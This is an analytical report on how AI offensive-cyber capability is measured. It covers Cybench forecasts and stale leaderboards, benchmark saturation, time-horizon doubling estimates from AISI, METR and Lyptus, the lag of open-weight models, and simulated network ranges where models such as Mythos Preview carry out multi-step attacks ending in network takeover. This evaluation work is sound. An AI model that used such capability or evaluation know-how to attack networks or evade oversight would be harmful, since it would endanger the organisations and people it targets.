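Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, helped to analyse the results. Of five questions about benchmarks, forecasters were furthest off on Cybench, where their forecast was 20 points too low. They were also 13 points too low on a test of ordinary computer use. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, they were too high, with a median forecast of 88% against a result of 80.9%. Their median forecasts for tests of machine-learning research and advanced mathematics were almost exactly right.

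Most of these forecasters had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They still underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points, so a more typical group would probably have underestimated it by more.

One likely cause is the 35% figure the organisers gave them. Binksmith and colleagues later explained that they did not know about US AISI's 45% for o1 while the survey was running. They attributed the 35% to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that attribution matches the December report but not the November one. The survey opened before the December report came out, so the organisers may have taken the best score in the November report and assumed it belonged to the model named in its title.

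The baseline was correct when the survey opened. It went out of date on 18 December, more than a month before the survey closed, when a public government report on o1 was published with a score ten points higher. OpenAI announced its o3 model two days later. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 ranked forecasters, about two-thirds, submitted their predictions after that announcement and so used an outdated baseline.

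The outdated 35% figure might account for half of the forecast error, provided that forecasters started from it and added the growth they expected. The median forecaster predicted a rise of 27 points from 35%. The same rise from 45% would have given 72%, which is still 10 points too low. Working with odds instead of points gives nearly the same answer, because the forecast roughly tripled the odds of solving a task, and tripling them from 45% gives 71%.

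There is some reason to doubt that they did. The survey's starting figure for SWE-bench Verified, 55%, was also out of date for some respondents. The organisers changed it only after several weeks, by which time o3 had reached 71.7%. Some forecasters evidently reasoned from the lower figure, yet the median forecast was too high.

Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen respondents had written and found two other causes. Some respondents described the benchmark as hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which might draw scrutiny. Both seem plausible causes of the remaining 10 points, although the few dozen who volunteered explanations may not represent the other respondents. The first is also connected to the baseline, because Cybench will look harder, and its trend flatter, to someone who thinks the best model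 solves 14 tasks than to someone who knows that it solves 18.

The second reason, the expectation of secrecy, looks stronger in hindsight than the result suggests. In May 2025, according to Binksmith and colleagues, still nobody had published a Cybench score for o3. OpenAI had reported that o3 scored 58% on the company's own professional-level puzzles, up from 23% for o1, but outsiders can't run those. The 82% almost certainly came from Anthropic, which published the same score for Opus 4.5 in November 2025. If Anthropic hadn't published it, the forecasters who expected secrecy might have been right.

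The 82% score also follows the survey's rules only loosely. It covers 39 tasks instead of the original 40, which is a minor difference, but it also allows only one attempt per task where the rules allowed ten, so the forecasters probably missed by more than 20 points. Ten attempts had raised Sonnet 4.5 from 60% to 76.5%. Opus 4.5 had less room to improve, but it would very likely have gained something. Anthropic later corrected the single-attempt score to 89%, which also suggests a larger miss. The Cybench section of the system card doesn't give a cost per task, so readers can't check from it whether the score met the survey's rule on computing.

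A few people did better. An early snapshot of the *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* on the forecasting site Metaculus shows an estimate of 70.3% for the same question, though from only eight forecasters. Metaculus later showed 82.6% from nine, but some of them may have changed their forecasts after seeing Anthropic's result. Staff at the AI Futures Project, which helped to run the survey, also beat the median on Cybench. This seems to reflect a general expectation of fast progress rather than special insight into hacking, because the AI Futures Project reports that the same people expected too much progress on other benchmarks.

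### How a table goes out of date

The survey would have had a very different result if its organisers had relied on Cybench's public leaderboard. TakeoverBench's *Cyber-offense*, a page that tracks AI abilities relevant to a loss of human control, copies its Cybench scores from that board. In April 2026 it listed a best score of 55%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and noted that there had been no update for six months, so the board's best score at the end of 2025 was presumably the same. By that measure, the median forecast of 62% would have been too *high*, and AI hacking would seem to have improved more slowly than expected.

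The 55% score is sound. It represents 22 of 40 tasks and is close to the 60% Anthropic published for a single attempt by the same model. But newer models are missing, including several for which Anthropic had published single-attempt scores of 82% or more by April 2026. The 45% that US AISI found for o1 in 2024 is also missing. TakeoverBench lists "an active leaderboard featuring contemporary models" among its reasons for choosing Cybench, which was a fair reason at the time.

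Other tables had different gaps. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores, listed only two models for Cybench, Mythos Preview at 100% and xAI's Grok-4.1 Thinking at 39%. Its average for all models, 69.5%, was just the midpoint of those two scores. Stanford AIMS Lab, which publishes task-by-task results for many benchmarks, still had only eight models for Cybench in June 2026. Princeton HAL is a university project that runs the tests itself, and the top score on its *Cybench Leaderboard* is 25%, for o3-mini, a model from January 2025. The best AI system could solve a quarter of the tasks, just over half or all of them, depending on the site.

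Tables fall behind partly because someone has to run the test again for each new model. Princeton HAL lists the cost of one run through the 40 tasks as $5.88 with o3-mini and $265.89 with GPT-4.5, which scored lower. Ten attempts at every task with GPT-4.5 would have cost about $2,700. A large AI company could easily afford this, but a university group would have to find the money for every expensive new model, as well as the staff time to repair broken tasks and check the logs. The group gets little in return, since academics build careers more on new benchmarks than on maintaining old ones.

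Outside groups may be unable to measure a model's hacking ability even when they can afford the tests. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so most outside groups couldn't have tested it. Models on general release may refuse every task, as Claude Fable 5 did.

Companies have the access and money to run the tests, and they do, but they publish the results in their own documents. The 82% for Opus 4.5 appears in a single sentence on page 150 of a system card just over 150 pages long. Companies don't have to send their scores to a benchmark's maintainers, who don't have to look for them, so a score can be public without the table changing. Even the survey's organisers, who had every reason to look for the latest score, missed one on a US government website.

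Sites that copy from other sites add their own delays. TakeoverBench could have been more current than Cybench's leaderboard only if its editors had also searched system cards.

Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, notes that the official leaderboard of the best-known programming benchmark is also "infrequently updated". The benchmark's maintainers had just run the current generation of models, and he welcomed the results because they did not come from the AI companies.

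### Independent, company and copied scores

Filling the gaps in a table with scores from elsewhere makes the table more current, but it mixes results from people who ran the test in different ways.

Independent reruns remove the conflict of interest that a company has in testing its own product, but they don't necessarily produce a more accurate score. Three groups unconnected with OpenAI tested o1-preview on Cybench with single attempts. It scored 10% with Zhang and colleagues, 20% at Princeton HAL and 25.8% at US AISI. The highest score is probably the best guide to what the model could do, since agents can fail for many reasons unrelated to ability, such as too few steps or a clumsy scaffold. Outside testers also have less time with a new model than its developer does and may miss ways to improve its performance.

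Independent groups can make up for this by publishing more. Princeton HAL offers the full record of each run for download, so readers can see how an agent found a flag. US AISI had specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency review runs and comment on how realistic the tasks were.

Company figures, by contrast, come out early, often on the day of release, and from people who know how to get good results from the model. But outsiders usually can't check them. Opus 4.5 was listed at 82% for almost five months before Anthropic corrected its grading. That error had lowered the model's score. An error that raised it would have been just as hard for outsiders to detect, and a company might have been slower to look for it.

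As a compromise, the company can run the model and the benchmark's creators can check the records, as Anthropic arranged for ExploitBench. The creators then don't need access to the model or a large budget, and the company can't just publish a score that nobody outside has checked. This would catch grading errors and copied flags, but it can't reveal runs that the company never sent.

Copied tables carry the greatest risk because they tend to omit the test conditions. The industry magazine R&D World published a chart of how far Mythos Preview led its best competitor on 18 benchmarks. According to the source note in R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026), Anthropic ran Mythos with its own scaffold, while the competitors' scores came from each company's own publications and were not independently verified. The chart still gives a median lead of 13.1 points, which treats the rows as comparable.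 The companion table in R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* marks the Cybench scores of all three other models as not reported. One of the three is evidently Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic had published a Cybench score of 100% for that model in the same system card.

A worse case is Wizwand's *Cybersecurity Challenge Solving on Cybench 33-challenge*, an automatically collected table whose top entry, dated May 2026, is "CSI::Claude" at 45.5%. The number comes from the scaffold comparison by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues. The model was their own alias2-mini, and "Claude" refers only to the Claude Code software around it. The table lists the cost, running time and number of commands but not the model's name, so a reader could easily take the entry for a Claude model and wonder why it scored so far below Anthropic's 100%.

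Articles that retell the record can also introduce mistakes. AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) begins with GPT-4o as the best model, at 12.5%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet already had 17.5% at the benchmark's launch. Checking the original document usually settles such questions, but the o1 report contradicts itself. Its summary gives the model 46% on UK AISI's apprentice-level puzzles, and its results section gives 36%. The institutes' web page also gives 36%, so the summary is probably wrong.

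### CyberGym's standings and what an entry should state

CyberGym has 1,507 real software flaws, enough that chance barely affects its scores. A score of 83% has a standard error of about 1 point, compared with 6 points on Cybench. But test conditions still differ as much as ever, so a larger benchmark doesn't solve this problem.

Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 scored 28.9% with one attempt and 66.7% with 30. In April 2026 it reported that Opus 4.6 scored 67% with one attempt. A table that kept only each model's highest score would show the two models roughly tied. With one attempt each, Opus 4.6 scored more than twice as high, although a $2 spending limit may have slightly lowered Sonnet 4.5's score.

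By June 2026 the CyberGym table at LLM Stats listed seven models, all with scores from their own developers. GPT-5.5 had 81.8%, and the open-weight model GLM-5.1 was sixth with 68.7%. Mythos Preview's system card gives it a score of 83%. The gap of about one point between Mythos and GPT-5.5 is about the size of the statistical error, and far smaller than the 38 points Sonnet 4.5 gained from extra attempts and money. Unless both companies tested under the same conditions, nobody can tell which model is better at this test.

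The board that Wang and colleagues maintain for CyberGym is better designed. It has columns for the model, success rate, agent software, number of trials, date and source, and every entry uses the same level of guidance. The trials column alone would prevent the false tie. But the board has no columns for the spending limit or the number of flaws tested, which also matter. GPT-5's 22.0% in 2025, for example, came from a sample of 300.

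For a reader to be able to check an unguided score, the entry would need to state:

- the exact version of the model, who ran it and when;
- which tasks they ran, and why they left any out;
- how many attempts the model had, and whether the score is an average or the best result;
- the scaffold, the tools, and whether the agent could search the web;
- the limits on steps, tokens, time or money;
- which safeguards were active, and how many runs ended in a refusal;
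- where to find the original document and, if possible, the records of the runs.

By this standard, Opus 4.5's score of 82% needs a longer entry. Anthropic tested the model in November 2025 on 39 of 40 tasks, leaving one out for infrastructure and time reasons, and averaged the results of single attempts. The agent had a code editor and a terminal on a Kali Linux machine, and Anthropic saw no sign that refusals lowered its performance. In April 2026, the company corrected its grading and published 89% for the same model on 35 tasks. The entry would still lack the spending limit and the run records, but a reader could use it to see which other scores are comparable.

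Some public tables already come close to this. Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1*, a separate test of finding and repairing security flaws, was up to date in November 2026 and lists the average cost, tokens and time for each model. The leading model, Wonder, scored 80.4% at $3.66 per test, while GPT-6 Luna, in fifth place, scored 76.3% at 13 cents. A defender with thousands of programs to check might well prefer Luna because of its lower cost.

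### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. Cybench reached this point in early 2026. According to AI World, Anthropic already called it saturated in its February system card for Opus 4.6. In April Anthropic wrote that Cybench was "no longer sufficiently informative" about the best models, and said it might stop reporting results on capture-the-flag benchmarks altogether.

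Cybench is saturated, so it can't measure the improvement from Opus 4.6 in February to Mythos Preview in April. Both models score 100% after Anthropic's correction. On CyberGym, however, Opus 4.6 scores 67% and Mythos 83%. Anthropic also had both models try to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and found Mythos far more successful.

The usual error calculation also fails for perfect scores. At 100% the formula gives a standard error of zero, but success on 35 tasks doesn't prove that a model never fails. A model that could solve only 92% of all puzzles of this kind would still have about a 5% chance of solving 35 randomly chosen ones. Mythos Preview's perfect score is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 8% on similar new puzzles. Anthropic ran each task ten times, which shows that the model is consistent on those 35 but adds little information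 about other puzzles.

Saturation can also leave an old table permanently out of date. Once companies stop running a test, there are no new scores to add, and maintainers have little reason to spend money on a benchmark that every leading model would pass. A table whose top score was 55% at its last update may still show 55% long after the test has become too easy.

Government testers have had the same problem with their private puzzles. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that every leading model had fully solved UK AISI's basic tasks by February 2026. The models' scores still differed on the institute's expert-level puzzles that spring. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos is within the margin of error. AISI had also put Mythos at 73% on expert-level puzzles in April, and the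 gap between its two figures for Mythos is larger than GPT-5.5's lead.

Testers can delay saturation by making the test conditions harder instead of the puzzles. On one of its task sets, UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per attempt and uses a simple scaffold. It acknowledges that both choices artificially lower success rates. Without the token limit, the newest models would succeed so often that the institute could no longer measure differences between them. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solve the longest tasks in the set nearly every time.

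## Task length as a measure of progress

A percentage can't rise above 100, which makes it a poor measure of progress over many years. When a test becomes saturated, as Cybench has, its harder replacement starts a new series of scores with no link to the old one. How much a score rises also depends on the mix of tasks. If a benchmark has many puzzles of nearly the same difficulty, a slightly better model may solve them all.

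Time horizons replace a percentage score with a length of time. A model's time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length has no upper limit, so one scale can cover models that complete tasks ranging from one minute to a week, if someone keeps adding longer tasks.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) sets out a simple model of how the two measures are related. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, all of which must succeed, and the agent fails each one with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. The longest task it can complete with probability $q$ then has

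$$n = \frac{\ln q}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/q)}{\varepsilon}$$

steps. An agent that fails 2% of steps has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 34 steps. If it fails only 1%, the figure is 69. Its accuracy on single steps has risen by one point, from 98% to 99%, but the length of task it can handle has doubled. If the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals, accuracy creeps towards 100% while the horizon grows exponentially. Real steps vary in difficulty and agents can often recover from mistakes, so the model is only a rough explanation of why horizons might grow this way.

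### How testers calculate a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, developed the method for software tasks, and researchers who study hacking have borrowed it. According to emptysqua.re's *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR timed people on each task, paid them extra for speed or success, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For two people who take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. People failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. Leaving out failed attempts probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, since slow workers are most likely to run out of time. Testers ask experts to estimate the length of tasks that nobody has timed.

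Next, the testers run each model on all the tasks and record its successes and failures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next step, which is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near 100% on short tasks to near 0% on long ones. One way to write it is

$$P(\text{success}\mid t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h_{50}-\log_2 t)}}$$

where $t$ is the task's length, $h_{50}$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls. The logarithm means that going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two. When $t$ equals $h_{50}$, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%.

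Setting the probability to 80% gives the relation between the two horizons:

$$h_{80}=h_{50}\cdot 2^{-\ln 4/\beta}\approx h_{50}\cdot 2^{-1.39/\beta}$$

With a slope of 0.6, for example, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, so a model that completes 80-minute tasks 50% of the time completes 16-minute tasks 80% of the time. With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is 38% of the 50% horizon. The two horizons double at the same rate if the slope is the same for every model, but the 80% horizon grows faster if newer models have steeper curves.

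Finally, the testers plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential:

$$H(d)=H_0\cdot 2^{d/D}$$

Here $d$ is the number of months since the starting date, $H_0$ is the horizon at that date and $D$ is the doubling time. The fit normally includes only models that were among the best at release, because a weak new model is no evidence that the best ones have stopped improving.

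The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a human would need for the task. The agent itself may finish in minutes or run all night. The 80% in an 80% horizon is an average across tasks of that length, so the agent may always solve some of them and never solve others.

### AISI's two doubling times

AISI applies the method to its narrow cyber suite, a set of self-contained tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the suite has 96 tasks. They range from problems for people with technical training but little security knowledge to problems for specialists with ten or more years of experience.

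In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, puts the 50% horizon at under ten minutes in early 2023 and more than an hour by mid-2025. It describes eight months as "an estimated upper bound" on the doubling time, so AISI already thought that progress might be faster.

By February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. It published this figure in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which explains unusually carefully what a time horizon means. In AISI's set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if it had 2.5 million tokens per task and the tasks resembled those in the suite.

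The choice between the two doubling times makes a large difference. Starting from 16 minutes, the horizon after 14.1 months would be

$$16\times 2^{14.1/4.7}=16\times 2^{3}=128\text{ minutes}$$

at the faster rate, but only

$$16\times 2^{14.1/8}\approx 54\text{ minutes}$$

at the slower one. After three years the figures would be about 54 hours and 6 hours. These are illustrations of the arithmetic rather than forecasts, and AISI warns against treating its curve as either a prediction or a law.

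The doubling times of 8 months and 4.7 months are measured over different periods. The data in the December report go back to early 2023, whereas the 4.7-month trend starts in late 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. Leaving out the slower early period shortens the doubling time even if the pace hasn't changed since, so the drop doesn't mean that progress nearly doubled in speed between November and February.

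METR's software results also depend on the starting date. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives METR's doubling time for the 50% horizon as 196 days (about 6.4 months) over 2019 to 2025 and 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023. The 95% intervals, 162 to 223 days and 107 to 161 days, nearly overlap. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons since late 2024, close to its own figure for hacking.

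Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives a good reason to start a separate trend in late 2024. It found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four general measures. Two separate lines fitted these three best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a sudden jump between them. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. But several other curves fitted almost as well on individual measures. Companies also changed several things at once in those months, so the data can't show how much of the acceleration came from reasoning itself.

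The doubling time of 4.7 months is quite uncertain. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others, which could be too long or too short. It fitted the trend to a small number of models, so it refitted it with each one left out in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. No single model is therefore responsible for the result, but this check can't detect an error that affects every model, such as a bad estimate of how long the hardest tasks take people.

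### The models above the trend

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both of AISI's trends. AISI can't tell how far above, because its tasks are too short to show where these models start to fail.

Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. With 2.5 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. A fitted curve can only show the task length at which success falls to 80% if the model fails some tasks. Without enough failures among the long tasks, horizons of 15 hours and 50 hours may fit the results almost equally well, so AISI's error bars for these models extend far upwards. Few people have attempted the six long tasks, so their lengths are also uncertain.

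METR has the same difficulty with software. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced new tasks, acknowledges that few of them are beyond the latest models. As a result, small choices in the analysis have started to matter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularization, the part of a fit that discourages extreme curves. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. A 20% reduction removes about a third of a doubling. If it applied only to the end of the 14.1-month example above, three doublings would become 2.7, and the doubling time would lengthen from 4.7 months to 5.3.

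Epoch AI's index of several hacking benchmarks supports AISI's finding that the April models were unusual. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Some of the disagreement about Mythos arises because there are two versions, an early internal one and the much stronger one that partners received in April. AISI also found that a newer version did better than the one it first tested, so a model's name alone may not identify which horizon is meant.

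Two models released in the same month can show that the horizon has jumped, but not whether the pace of progress has changed, because estimating a new slope requires models from different dates. In May, UK AISI left open whether the pace had changed. By late November 2026, it had tested newer models such as GPT-6 Astra for other purposes, but its blog listed no newer post devoted to the doubling time.

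### How the token limit changes the trend

AISI's 2.5-million-token limit keeps time horizons measurable and comparable over time. But it lowers newer models' scores more than older models', so it also affects the trend.

Older models gained little from a larger token budget. Many soon stopped making progress because they lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from failures, according to work UK AISI published with the security company Irregular in March 2026. Newer models can use extra tokens to solve more tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a failed run may therefore mean only that the agent ran out of budget.

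The token limit also mainly affects long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a study from the summer of 2026, measured the fewest tokens with which any agent had solved each of 78 AISI tasks and 211 METR tasks. That number rose roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a person, with a lot of variation. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite were solved only when agents had 10 million tokens or more.

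When AISI recalculated the horizons with 50 million tokens per task, one recent model's 80% horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours, and the frontier horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend for models released over the previous year became about 60% steeper. That change would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to just under three months, but this is only a rough guide because the two fits cover different periods.

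The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task AISI described in May takes 12 hours. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the figure comes from extending the curve past the data. The 2-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's perfect record on the six longest tasks under the same limit. A model that solves all the long tasks but fails some shorter ones will have a flatter curve, so its 80% point can fall far below the length of the longest tasks it solves. In that case, task length is a poor predictor of which tasks the model will fail.

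Neither budget gives a definitive doubling time. The low limit shows what agents can do cheaply, and the high one is closer to what they can do for someone willing to pay. AISI reports that 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. At that rate, 2.5 million tokens would cost about $2 and 50 million about $43. Even $43 is less than the $60 hourly pay of the professional Lin and colleagues used for comparison, so the high-budget horizon seems more relevant to a serious attacker.

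### Lyptus Research's study

Lyptus Research, a small group in Sydney, carried out the main study of hacking horizons outside government. It grew out of a project by its founder, Sean Peters. In July 2025, Peters used five benchmarks, with tasks from half a second to 25 hours long, to estimate a doubling time of about five months and a 50% horizon of only six minutes for the best models (*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, 2025). In its report, AISI put the 50% horizon at over an hour by mid-2025.

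Peters's estimates of human times may be a large part of the reason his horizons were so much shorter than METR's for software. He estimated the length of other contest puzzles mainly from Cybench's first solve times, which are the times of the fastest team among hundreds or thousands. When a commenter raised this, Peters agreed that it could explain much of the difference. If a typical expert takes ten times as long as the fastest team, a six-minute horizon becomes an hour.

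An error like this needn't affect the doubling time. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor, and the slope of the trend stays the same. The slope would change only if the error varied with task length, for instance if the fastest team's advantage were much greater on hard puzzles than on easy ones. That seems quite possible, so inaccurate human times could distort the trend as well as the horizons.

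Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, listed the other weaknesses that November. Each model had only one attempt per task, many of the human times were estimates made with AI help, and all the longer tasks were contest puzzles. He and Jack Payne planned to pay security experts for better estimates, run each model three to five times and add tasks based on flaws in real software.

*Offensive Cyber Time Horizons* came out in April 2026. According to Clark, in *Import AI 452*, the study covers seven benchmarks: Cybench, CyberGym, InterCode-CTF, the New York University puzzles, CVE-Bench (attacks on known flaws in web applications), and two sets of command-line tasks, CyBashBench and NL2Bash. The data set has 291 tasks, and ten professional hackers helped calibrate the time estimates for them.

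Lyptus found that 50% horizons have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The newest models it tested, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives GPT-2's horizon in 2019 as 30 seconds. An increase from 30 seconds to 3.2 hours is a factor of 384, or 8.6 doublings. Over seven years, that is one doubling every 9.8 months, the same as the fitted rate since 2019.

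Those horizons are for a budget of two million tokens per task. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Five times the budget therefore made the horizon 3.4 times as long, while AISI found that 20 times the budget made it about seven times as long at the frontier. In both cases, each doubling of the budget lengthened the horizon by roughly 60% to 70%. These results are closer than one might expect, given that the studies used different tasks, models and success thresholds.

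| | AISI | Lyptus |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 96, in its own suite | 291, with seven benchmarks covered |
| Human times | Experts timed on over a third, estimates for the rest | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals |
| Main success threshold | 80% | 50% |
| Main token limit | 2.5 million | 2 million |
| Doubling time | 4.7 months since late 2024 | 5.7 months since 2024, 9.8 since 2019 |
| Doubling time published | May 2026 | April 2026 |

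The two sets of horizons aren't directly comparable because they use different thresholds. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example, Lyptus's horizon of 3.2 hours at 50% would be about 39 minutes at 80%. That is close to the 40 minutes AISI reported for one recent model at its lower token limit, but the slope is an assumption and the match may be a coincidence.

AISI has the advantage of direct timing for a large minority of its tasks. Lyptus has three times as many tasks and has published its data, so outsiders can refit the curves with other assumptions. But Lyptus uses public benchmarks, so some models may have seen the solutions in training. Contamination would lengthen the horizons of newer models most, because more write-ups were online by the time their training data ended, and this would make the estimated doubling time too short.

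The doubling times of 4.7 and 5.7 months support each other to some extent, because the two groups chose their tasks and estimated human times separately. But both groups used METR's method and similar token limits, and tested models from the same few companies, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the method itself is sound.

Joel Becker recommended the grants that paid for the Lyptus study, so he is not a neutral judge. He wrote on Lyptus Research's funding page, *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*, that the study "compares favorably to UK AISI's analogous work", but he also guessed that the newest models would solve all its tasks. Peters agreed that larger budgets would exhaust the data set. He added that the results can overstate what models can do, since breaking into an organisation that is defending itself is very different from solving isolated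 tasks.

### How far open-weight models trail

Dates can also measure the distance between two groups of models. AISI does this for open-weight models and closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. It finds the closed model whose results are most similar to those of a new open one and counts the months between their releases:

$$\text{lag}=\text{release date of open model}-\text{release date of comparable closed model}$$

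In its July 2026 study, AISI used 70 of its 96 narrow tasks to compare the results with earlier ones. Each model had five attempts at each task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The strongest open model, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February, a lag of four months. This held at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. The open models also did about as well as the same closed models when AISI used all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens.

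On AISI's simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. AISI therefore estimates an overall lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. On one network, though, DeepSeek V4-Pro must have lagged by more than seven months, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading closed models for hacking even then.

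The method can't measure small changes in the lag, because leading closed models come out months apart. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If an open model's results fall between theirs, the estimated lag varies by about three months depending on which of the two AISI considers closer. The comparison includes only two recent open models, so it is plausible but not certain that the lag has narrowed since 2025.

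Lyptus estimated a similar lag, 5.7 months, for the earlier open model GLM-5. Lyptus's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 is also 5.7 months, so on that trend a model this far behind can handle tasks half as long as frontier models can. With AISI's shorter doubling time of 4.7 months, a model four months behind can handle tasks 55% as long, and a model seven months behind can handle tasks 36% as long. If the frontier speeds up, open models can therefore fall further behind in task length even when their lag in months stays the same.

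AISI's comparison gives each model the same number of tokens, although open models are usually cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A comparison at equal cost would let the open models make more or longer attempts, and would probably show a shorter lag.

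None of these lags covers the jump in April 2026. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February, so its four-month lag is not direct evidence of how long an open model will take to match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested a newer model, Kimi K3, whose developer had said it would release the weights at the end of that month. They found that it still trailed the leading American closed models at hacking.

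## Unguided attacks on simulated networks

AISI's cyber ranges are simulated computer networks in which an attack takes many connected steps. They take longer to complete than the self-contained tasks that had become too easy for the best models by the spring of 2026. AISI estimates that one of the ranges would take a human about 20 hours.

Most of what an agent finds on a simulated network is of no use to it, whereas someone solving a puzzle knows that the target has a weakness. The eight simulated company networks in *AgentCyberRange*, for example, include services with no weakness. Each machine can also reach only some of the others, so an agent can't test every machine from where it starts and has to work out where to go next.

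The steps on a range also depend on one another. An agent that gets stuck at the tenth step can't skip to the eleventh, as it could with separate puzzles. It has to notice the problem, work out what went wrong and find another way forward. Information it finds on one machine may not become useful until hours later, on another. Few single puzzles test memory and recovery over such a long attempt.

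### Steps and completions

AISI scores its older ranges by the number of runs in which the agent completes the whole attack and by the average number of steps it completes. The average gives partial credit without the hints that Cybench's subtasks provide.

How often a model finishes a range and how many steps it completes on average can give different impressions of the same runs. The Last Ones, for example, is a range with 32 steps, from first exploring a company network to taking it over completely. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

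Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs, or about 220 steps in total. The three complete runs account for 96 of them, so the seven failed runs averaged just under 18, only slightly more than the average Opus 4.6 run. About four-fifths of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three runs it finished.

Step counts from different ranges aren't comparable, because each designer decides what counts as a step. If all $n$ steps are equally hard and independent, an agent that finishes a share $P$ of its runs must complete each step with probability

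$$p = P^{1/n}$$

A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, which implies a success rate of 98.4% per step. It finished AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. That range has only seven steps, so the implied success rate is 84% per step. The implied failure rate per step is about ten times as high on Cooling Tower, so each of its steps must involve much more work, or much harder work.

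### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

On both ranges the agent starts with access to the network, so neither tests whether it could break in from outside. The networks are small and have no defenders or defensive software, and the agent is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit AISI uses for its time horizons.

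| Model | Published | The Last Ones, runs finished | The Last Ones, average steps | Cooling Tower, runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – | – |

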